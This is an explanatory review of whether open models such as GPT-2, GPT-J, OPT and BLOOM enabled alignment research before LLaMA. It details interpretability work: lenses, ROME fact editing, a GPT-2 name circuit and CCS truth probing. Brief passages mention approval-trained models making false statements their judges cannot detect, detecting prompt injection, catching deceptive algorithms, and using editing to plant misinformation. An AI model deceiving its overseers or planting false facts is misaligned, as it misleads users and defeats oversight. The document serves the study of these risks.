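# Whether GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM already enabled academic alignment research before 2023

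## Which open models existed before 2023, and what is the dispute about them?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Between 2020 and 2022, most companies that built the largest models kept them on their own servers, but a few developers published theirs for others to download. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019. The volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2021 and 2022. In 2022, Meta also released OPT, and a research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and within weeks university groups had turned it into assistants resembling ChatGPT.

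Alignment research is work on making AI models act as intended. By March 2023, anyone with a suitable computer had been free to download language models and examine their internals for four years. Many people still credit LLaMA with opening alignment research to universities, and Stanford's Alpaca team gave that view some support that month by complaining that academics had no capable instruction-following model to study. The dispute is over what academics could do with the earlier models and what they did do, and the answer may well differ between kinds of research.

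### What the terms mean

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, set out the usual definition of a language model. Cut a text into tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, where a token is a word, a part of a word or a single character. The model gives the whole text a probability by multiplying its predictions for each token, given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

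To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The model's predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it calculates with. Training adjusts them until the model gives high probability to the words that come next in a large body of text. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion weights and BLOOM has 176 billion. Anyone with the file of weights and a big enough computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run, whatever its licence says about use.

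A base model has been trained only on this prediction task. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-2 was trained "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text". Because a base model continues whatever text it receives, it may respond to a question with an answer or with four more questions, as in an exam paper. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it does what the user asks. Willison (2023), in *24th March 2023*, wrote that raw GPT-J was extremely difficult to interact with, but that it felt a lot more like ChatGPT after the software company Databricks trained it on the 52,000 examples Stanford had used for Alpaca.

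In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model.

White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given text) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the output). Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, is very difficult without it. API access means using a model through its owner's servers, which usually limits researchers to sending and receiving text. OpenAI offered outsiders only API access to GPT-3, its 2020 model with up to 175 billion parameters.

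API access can hamper even research that looks only at outputs. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) compared Meta's largest model with GPT-3 on recognising racist and sexist statements. With a few worked examples and a choice of yes, no or neither, OPT scored 0.812 and GPT-3 scored 0.672, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They could only guess why, partly because nobody outside OpenAI could tell exactly which system the API was running. The unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT's training data may have helped it, or OpenAI's servers may have added safety controls that the original GPT-3 did not have.

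Private training data causes a similar problem. Other researchers had found that GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in its training text. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) saw no reason to expect GPT-3 to differ, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released its training data.

### The models

| Model | Maker | Released | Parameters | Training data |
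|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February, May, August and November 2019 | 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion, in that order | WebText, 40GB of internet text |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | The Pile, about 800GB of text from 22 sources |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | The Pile |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | The Pile |
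| OPT | Meta AI | May 2022 | 125 million to 66 billion; a 175-billion version on request | About 180 billion tokens of books, news and web text, part of the Pile, and Reddit |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 (paper in November) | 176 billion | ROOTS, 1.61TB in 46 natural and 13 programming languages |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and it published the largest version only after nine months. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo sixteen months later. The group had formed in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3. In its first-year retrospective, EleutherAI (2021) recalled leaving the finished GPT-Neo models in storage for months because nobody expected much interest in such small models. GPT-J took about five weeks to train (InfoQ, 2021) and performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size.

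According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), each of the group's main releases was the largest public English model of its type at the time. This claim excludes Megatron, an 11-billion-parameter model that performed worse than much smaller ones. An early version of *GPT-NeoX-20B*, archived on 10 February 2022, made the same claim for the 20-billion-parameter model. Meta had by then released models of up to 13 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX-20B lost its lead before the end of 2022, when OPT and BLOOM reached the size of GPT-3. Terms of use varied. GPT-NeoX-20B had a permissive licence, while Meta had to approve each applicant for the largest OPT model.

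### What "enabled" could mean

Someone who says that these models enabled alignment research may mean that the research was possible with them, that academics did it, or that it would not have happened without them. People switch between these claims, though each needs different evidence.

Whether a study was possible depends on the model's capability and on the methods and data available at the time. GPT-J's weights had been public for 21 months when Databricks tuned it into a rough assistant, so the base model had been capable enough all along. But Alpaca's 52,000 examples did not exist in 2021, and neither did Alpaca itself, the demonstration that Databricks copied.

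In August 2019, OpenAI named four research partners that were already studying GPT-2, including the then-unreleased full-size version. Cornell University was testing how readily people believed the model's text, and the University of Oregon was developing probes for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could detect GPT-2's output after further training, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was looking at use by extremists. By November, OpenAI reported that the Middlebury group had tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Because these partners had access by arrangement, their work is better evidence of academic interest in GPT-2 than of what a public download made possible.

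The claim that research would not have happened otherwise is the hardest to establish, because it depends on whether researchers would have had substitutes. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Those replicas might have served as substitutes if OpenAI had not released GPT-2, but they might also have stayed private, because several developers of similar models were following OpenAI's example and withholding their larger versions.

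In the summer of 2021, a researcher who wanted an English model of about six billion parameters had no good alternative to EleutherAI's GPT-J, but Meta had supplied one by early 2022. Universities were unlikely to train one themselves. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that no American academic institution had ever trained a language model of 20 billion parameters or more, though she allowed that some American academics had joined projects led by others (*EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). Le Scao and colleagues, writing for a separate project called BigScience, said that EleutherAI had been the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China before BigScience began.

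"Alignment research" is also ambiguous. In the broad sense it includes work on toxicity, bias, privacy and truthfulness in current models, while in the narrow sense it covers only work aimed at controlling more capable future systems. Black and colleagues drew a similar distinction between AI ethics researchers, who deal mainly with current technology and its near relatives, and AI alignment researchers, who deal mainly with future systems of human or superhuman intelligence. They admitted that this oversimplified a complex debate. Oregon's bias probes are alignment research in the broad sense, but probably not in the narrow one.

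### EleutherAI's case for release

In a 2021 post titled *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI argued mainly that some important safety work is possible only with large pretrained models, and that interpretability in particular requires access to the model itself. Size mattered because some abilities worth studying, such as improving at a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, appear only in larger models. The group also thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be a scaled-up version of these models, in which case researchers should study them while they were still harmless. A model the size of GPT-3 seemed safe to release because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, but EleutherAI said it would not release one with a quadrillion parameters because nobody could know what such a system might do.

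The rest of the post discussed the harms of release. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that simply building a bigger model worked. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, well-funded bad actors certainly could, and that keeping weights private would mostly hold back people trying to study attacks and defend against them.

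A reader could accept everything in the post about the downsides and still doubt the promised benefit, because it depended on safety researchers using the models, which in 2021 was a forecast. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, was lukewarm about the reasoning but welcomed having it in writing. In *Import AI 253*, he contrasted this with Google, which was supplying some of the computing power without explaining why (Clark, 2021).

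A year later, Black and colleagues wrote that the benefits were "not hypothetical" and listed seven works that earlier public releases had "explicitly enabled". Three concern what models memorise from their training data and the resulting privacy risks. One is TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Two concern models' internal workings: a 2020 blog post on the "logit lens", a method for reading a model's provisional predictions partway through its computation, and a 2022 paper on locating and editing facts stored in GPT. The remaining one examines misogyny and pornography in datasets that pair images with text.

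The list is good but limited evidence. It shows that people other than the models' makers had used open weights, at least once each, for studies that matter to alignment in the broad sense. The logit lens post predates every EleutherAI model, so it counts as evidence for GPT-2 only. Its author published it under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, so it is independent research but hardly academic in the usual sense. The study of image datasets is only loosely connected to downloadable language models. Black and colleagues described all seven as work on the limits and ethics of language models, but only the two on internals appear again in the paper's appendix as progress in interpretability for the sake of alignment.

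That appendix also lists hopes for alignment research in the narrow sense. The first is that interpretability could catch deceptive algorithms inside a model before they cause harm. Black and colleagues also suggested using a language model's grasp of human values as a source of reward for training other systems, and prompting models to write out their reasoning so that people can inspect it. They proposed studying the goal-directed characters that a model can simulate, and using models as assistants in alignment research. They were clear that GPT-NeoX-20B was not the system anyone needed to align. They hoped that experiments on it would carry over to later systems, but releasing the model could not by itself test that assumption.

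### Capabilities research or alignment research?

Some people who cared about alignment were unconvinced. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks from advanced AI among other causes, turned down an application for EleutherAI from its co-founder Connor Leahy. One of the fund's evaluators, the LessWrong user habryka, described the decision in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a published conversation with another user, OliviaJ. According to habryka, the fund told Leahy that EleutherAI's work "mostly seemed like capabilities-research", meaning work that makes AI more powerful, but that it would be interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people. This is one person's recollection, from an email that criticised Leahy on other grounds, and it does not give the fund's full reasoning.

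EleutherAI's own accounts differ somewhat on how central alignment was at the start. The 2021 retrospective described safety research as "always a primary motivation", though it also said the group began as a tinkering project by bored enthusiasts during the pandemic. Phang and colleagues gave replicating GPT-3 as the initial goal and claimed a focus on alignment "since its inception". According to a later EleutherAI post about its alignment work, many core members had thought alignment important, but "it was not the primary focus", and at first they mainly discussed it in a chat channel while working on other things. Alignment later became central for much of the leadership, and the founders left to research it full time at OpenAI and at Conjecture, a company that Leahy co-founded.

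EleutherAI's output best fits the modest version. By mid-2021 it had made its first contribution to the alignment literature, a single forum post on the implications of scaling. In October 2022, Phang and colleagues still described its interpretability research as unpublished. Looking back after its second year, EleutherAI counted 28 papers in 18 months and highlighted GPT-NeoX-20B, an image generator, an instruction-tuned model built with BigScience, a paper on open research and a protein-folding project. It explained that researchers had needed hands-on access to models like GPT-3, which at the time meant training them. Now that others were releasing models, it said, it was free to do the interpretability and alignment work it had wanted them for. By this account, the evaluator was right about what EleutherAI spent its time on, though EleutherAI may have been sincere about its reasons.

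Neither point settles what other people gained from the models. OpenAI said it released the full GPT-2 to help others detect its output and to give the field a test case in staged release. Zhang and colleagues wanted more people to study robustness, bias and toxicity in large models. The BigScience project cared most about language coverage and broad participation, and Phang and colleagues saw little or no interest there in technical alignment. In the best-known retrospective argument on the subject, GPT-2 played the larger part, although the developers' aims would suggest that EleutherAI's models did the most for alignment in the narrow sense and GPT-2 rather little.

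### Millidge's counterfactual

That argument comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote in November 2023 against the common view among alignment researchers that publishing model weights does net harm. He expects alignment to come from a lot of practical trial and error rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and nearly all the useful techniques so far need access to weights or activations. He guessed that the large labs together employ at most a few hundred people on the problem. There are far more academics and hobbyists, and they try a wider range of ideas because they do not all follow one another's work so closely. Most of them can take part only by using open-weight models.

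He imagined a 2019 decree that stopped all further releases of large models. The last one available would have been BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words but does not write continuous text. He thought some research would have survived, because a surprising amount of interpretability work used BERT and people could still have studied image-recognition networks. But he thought the field would have lost almost all the recent interpretability work on large language models, which relied on open models, "especially GPT2 and Llama". He wrote that until LLaMA, experiments with RLHF and other alignment approaches were "almost entirely the preserve of the big labs", and that in the eight months since there had been a flurry of them outside those labs.

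This is informed opinion, and Millidge presents it that way. He gives no count of papers and says there are too many to cite. His thought experiment supports the claim that open weights mattered, but the imagined decree removes GPT-2 and LLaMA together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the interpretability work would have gone ahead with GPT-2 alone. The essay doesn't mention GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT or BLOOM, which may be an oversight or may reflect how little they figured in the work he knew.

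The remark about RLHF also needs careful reading, because "almost entirely" allows exceptions. By October 2022, four months before LLaMA, EleutherAI had set up CarperAI, a lab for RLHF. If outsiders did little RLHF before 2023, that does not show that the available models were unfit for it. People may have lacked preference data, computing power, working code or a reason to try.

Millidge also raised the objection to his own view that alignment researchers may not need ever stronger models to experiment on, and that "maybe having GPT2 is enough". He doubted this but granted that someone could argue for it. If the world could coordinate on a stopping point, he would have preferred one around GPT-3, which he thought was too weak to threaten humanity's survival but useful as a small-scale version of a general AI. Three years after GPT-3 appeared, he thought researchers were still in the early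 stages of learning what they could from models of that level.

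## What did researchers learn about model internals from GPT-2 and GPT-J?

Before LLaMA appeared in February 2023, people outside the large AI companies had published four lines of work on language model internals that researchers still build on. Three began with GPT-2 and produced a way to read a prediction from every layer, a way to locate and rewrite a stored fact, and a map of the parts of the model that complete a simple sentence. The fourth used six models, including GPT-J, and produced a possible internal sign of truth.

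All of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and the smallest has 12. In each layer, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) add to the vector at each position in the text. The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while the MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. All four lines of work depend on white-box access to the intermediate vectors.

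### Reading a prediction from each layer

GPT-2 normally converts vectors into logits only at the end. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried the same conversion on the earlier layers, mostly with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If h is the vector after some layer, then

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

where LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns vectors into logits. Nothing in the design of a transformer guarantees a readable result, because each layer could keep its information in a different format.

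The results were readable. Very early layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right type, and the model had often come close to its final answer well before the last layer. In a test on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, some layers continued "We train GPT-3, an aut" with "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", before later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million". One exception was a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers, although a simple copying rule would have produced it at once.

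nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost immediately and works on the next one from then on. Two readers objected to the measure behind this, KL divergence, which gives different answers depending on which of two distributions is the reference. With the input as the reference, the jump after the first layer was much smaller, and the rare word "plasma" stayed prominent for many layers. nostalgebraist added these results to the post, which had already warned that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

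The bigger problem was that the lens worked poorly on some other open models. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported similar trouble with BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half of those models' layers, the lens's top guess was often the input token. In GPT-Neo the lens also favoured some words regardless of the text. At most layers its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large model in EleutherAI's Pythia family. A researcher who studied only GPT-2 could easily have assumed that the lens worked on transformers in general.

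Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adds a translation step for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The researchers trained the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the output as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model. Training a full set of these matrices and vectors took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the model families they tested, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B.

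A trained translator might pick up information that the model never uses. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in a Pythia model's vectors that most affected the lens, and erased them one at a time. The directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They also used the lens to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants text instructing a model to ignore its task. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but an existing method based on a single middle layer did just as well on those five. The tuned lens did better than that method on one task and worse on two.

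Critics have since questioned what the lenses reveal. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, information that a lens can decode may play no causal role in the prediction. The review adds that training a lens to match the final answer can hide the intermediate steps, and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips more of them than the logit lens does. The erasure experiment partly addresses these concerns by tying the lens to directions the model uses, but it does not show that each decoded guess is a real step in the computation. The two lenses also differ in early layers, where the logit lens mostly shows rare tokens and the tuned lens mostly shows common ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) attributes the rare tokens to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers.

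### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where in the model that fact sits. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and ran it three times on each fact, a procedure they called causal tracing:

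1. They ran the sentence normally and saved every internal vector.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but restored one saved vector at one layer and position, and checked how much of the answer's probability came back.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" in this example from 92.3% to 0.1%.

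Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately at that position, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention recovered 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the sentence.

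They tested the idea by changing a fact. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix W in a middle MLP as a lookup table. An input vector k, the key, goes in and a value Wk comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs the key that stands for the Space Needle. It runs the model on the name after 50 short random snippets of text and averages the vectors that reach W. Next it searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays the same sort of thing. ROME then replaces W with

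W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the key for the Space Needle, and C is an estimate, from Wikipedia text, of how keys usually vary. Multiplying out gives W′k* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the new table returns the Paris value for the Space Needle. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is one column times one row. The edit changes the output for other keys only to the extent that they overlap with C⁻¹k*, and C⁻¹ keeps that overlap small for common keys.

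An edit could easily make the model answer "Paris" for only one exact wording, or make it place every nearby landmark in Paris too. To test for both problems, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, with rewordings and with similar subjects that an edit should not affect. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, in the original wording and in rewordings, and how often it still gave the right answer a higher probability for a similar subject.

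| Model | Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
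| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

In one case, researchers used an editing method called ROME to make GPT-2 XL place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas two rival methods moved Millikan into medicine as well. Fifteen volunteers found that ROME's text fitted the new fact better than text from a more cautious form of fine-tuning, but was somewhat less fluent.

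Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool. It changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After ROME edits "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model can still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as it did before.

#### Did tracing find the right place?

ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing, because Meng and colleagues had traced facts to the middle layers and then edited them there. Hase and colleagues, from the University of North Carolina and Google, tested whether tracing predicted the best layer to edit for each individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers in turn. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there.

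Tracing results hardly helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful where tracing results were stronger (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At every layer tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible improvement, including for facts that tracing placed in other layers. The result held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods. Even in an editing task that Hase and colleagues designed to imitate tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

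They still considered tracing useful for showing where information travels through the model. Editing, in their view, depends on where a change can override that information, which can be a different place. Tracing had also helped to identify the last token of the subject's name as important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact equally well, which fits the finding that edits work at many layers. The results count against choosing a layer to edit by tracing, and against treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored there.

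Later tests of tracing have had mixed results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another, and the Eiffel Tower's to layer 12, 16 or 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in blanks. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success rose and fell together across layers (a correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. How well tracing predicts where editing will work may therefore depend on the model.

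ROME can also make a model collapse when it is applied repeatedly. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), describes this problem and a revised version, r-ROME, that addresses it. Even for single edits, r-ROME scored 92.22 overall, compared with 89.32 for the original. Meng and colleagues had warned that people could use editing to plant misinformation, and other researchers have since used the method's simplicity to counter such misuse. Because every ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) could identify the edited layer from traces in the weights.

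### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

ROME treats an MLP as a table and explains little of the computation around it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to account for a whole behaviour from input to output. All five researchers worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment group, and one was also at UC Berkeley. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, on a task simple enough to describe as a rule. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

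To find the responsible heads, they worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They took what a head computes on a sentence with three unrelated names, inserted it along one route through the model, and measured how far the right name's lead fell. A large drop meant that the route mattered. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. On the example sentence, the main part works as follows:

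1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads get the same information by another route. Previous-token heads have already marked the word after the first "John", which is "went", as coming after "John", and the induction heads find that mark.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information from the second "John". They change what the next group of heads looks for, steering it away from John.
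3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", now look mainly at "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower Mary's score instead. Wang and colleagues guessed that these reduce the model's confidence, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. To their surprise, disabling all three name movers cut the right name's lead by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. They selected eight of these heads as backup name movers.

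Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways and reported where it failed. When they disabled every other head by replacing its output with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead in the full model. Each part of the circuit also made some difference, though for some it was only about 1%. The hardest test was completeness, which requires that disabling the same heads in the circuit and the full model have the same effect, as it should if the circuit contains everything the model uses. The effects were roughly the same for random selections and whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, by up to 87% of the original lead. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as badly on that search.

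Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so a second mention of Mary should lead to more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, it was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found this way of causing errors without the circuit. They also left the role of the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

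A head-by-head map of a circuit in one model may not fit another model that behaves the same way. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of influential heads, but some of them did not attend to either name. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five versions that Stanford had trained from different random starting points. In OpenAI's model, the best pair of heads scored 0.466 on the study's measure. Reaching 0.9 took three heads, and the smallest set found that reached 0.95 had four. Each of Stanford's models reached 0.95 with two or three heads.

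How well a circuit matches the model also depends on the kind of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to extract circuits from GPT-2 on sentences that mention two people. These circuits matched the model less well on variants that added filler text or another person. This is weak evidence against the 2022 circuit, because the automatic circuits scored close to zero even on the sentences they came from.

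### Looking for truth without labels

The first three lines of work concerned how models produce their outputs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) addressed the possibility that those outputs are false. A model that imitates people will copy their errors, and a model trained for human approval may learn to make false statements that its judges cannot detect. If the model still represents the truth internally, a researcher might be able to read it there. This is close to alignment research in the narrow sense, because the method is meant for when people can no longer check the answers themselves.

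Burns and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and Peking University, called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two statements from it, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The model reads both, and CCS takes an internal vector for each. One obvious difference between the vectors is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from the first and the average "No" vector from the second. It then trains a probe, which is a simple formula that turns a vector into a number p between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

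[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could satisfy that by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The formula doesn't use correct answers, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

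They tested six models, all with weights that anyone could download, on ten datasets covering film reviews, topic classification, common sense and other tasks. The table compares CCS with two other ways of getting answers. One reads the model's output after correcting for any general bias towards one answer. The other is a probe trained on correct answers, which shows roughly how much CCS could find at best.

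| Model | Output | CCS | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. GPT-J was the only model in the group with the same basic design as GPT-3, and CCS did worst on it. GPT-J's own answers were only a little better than chance, but the probe trained on labels reached 78.1% accuracy using its internal vectors, so a weak model could evidently hold much more usable information than its answers showed.

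The most striking result came from UnifiedQA, whose output fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy when Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. CCS accuracy changed little, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the wrong answers mostly had little effect on the other models. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as wrong ones, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy. None of the tests involved a model that was lying, and Burns and colleagues said they knew of no way to set up such a test.

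#### What the probes find

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and Google Research disputed the central idea in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features inside a model besides truth would satisfy the consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. If h is 1 for any chosen set of questions and 0 for the rest, a probe that gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a probe for whether a statement is true from a probe for whether the question has an even number of words.

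The proof shows that such probes can exist, but CCS might still find truth in practice if truth is the most prominent feature in the vectors. To test whether CCS would pick up an unrelated feature instead, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, asked whether each was positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. With DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

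In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In another version, examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer about a new company. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so the same data and model could give either result. Farquhar and colleagues admitted that the probes may not track a character's beliefs and, in the film-review test, might only detect whether two words in the prompt matched.

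Burns had anticipated part of this objection in a 2022 post, arguing that even if a model has several truth-like features, there should be few enough to list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

Burns and colleagues found that principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, did nearly as well as CCS when applied to the differences between paired vectors (70.1% against 71.2%). They took this as a sign that truth is prominent inside models and easy to find. Scott Emmons, and later Farquhar and colleagues, took it as a sign that the consistency rule in CCS contributes very little, since the simpler method doesn't use it. The second interpretation is better supported, because the tests with planted words show that both methods pick up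 whatever is most prominent.

Some researchers have tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusts the vectors to remove other prominent features before the search begins. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that CCS does not reliably find a good probe on some datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that a newer method, which also uses no labels, scored 90.9% against 63.0% for CCS on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, and 77.0% against 67.0% on judging answers to school mathematics problems. When correct answers are available, training a probe on them is still simpler, and researchers later used such probes to steer a model's answers as well as read them.

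### Did the methods carry over to larger models?

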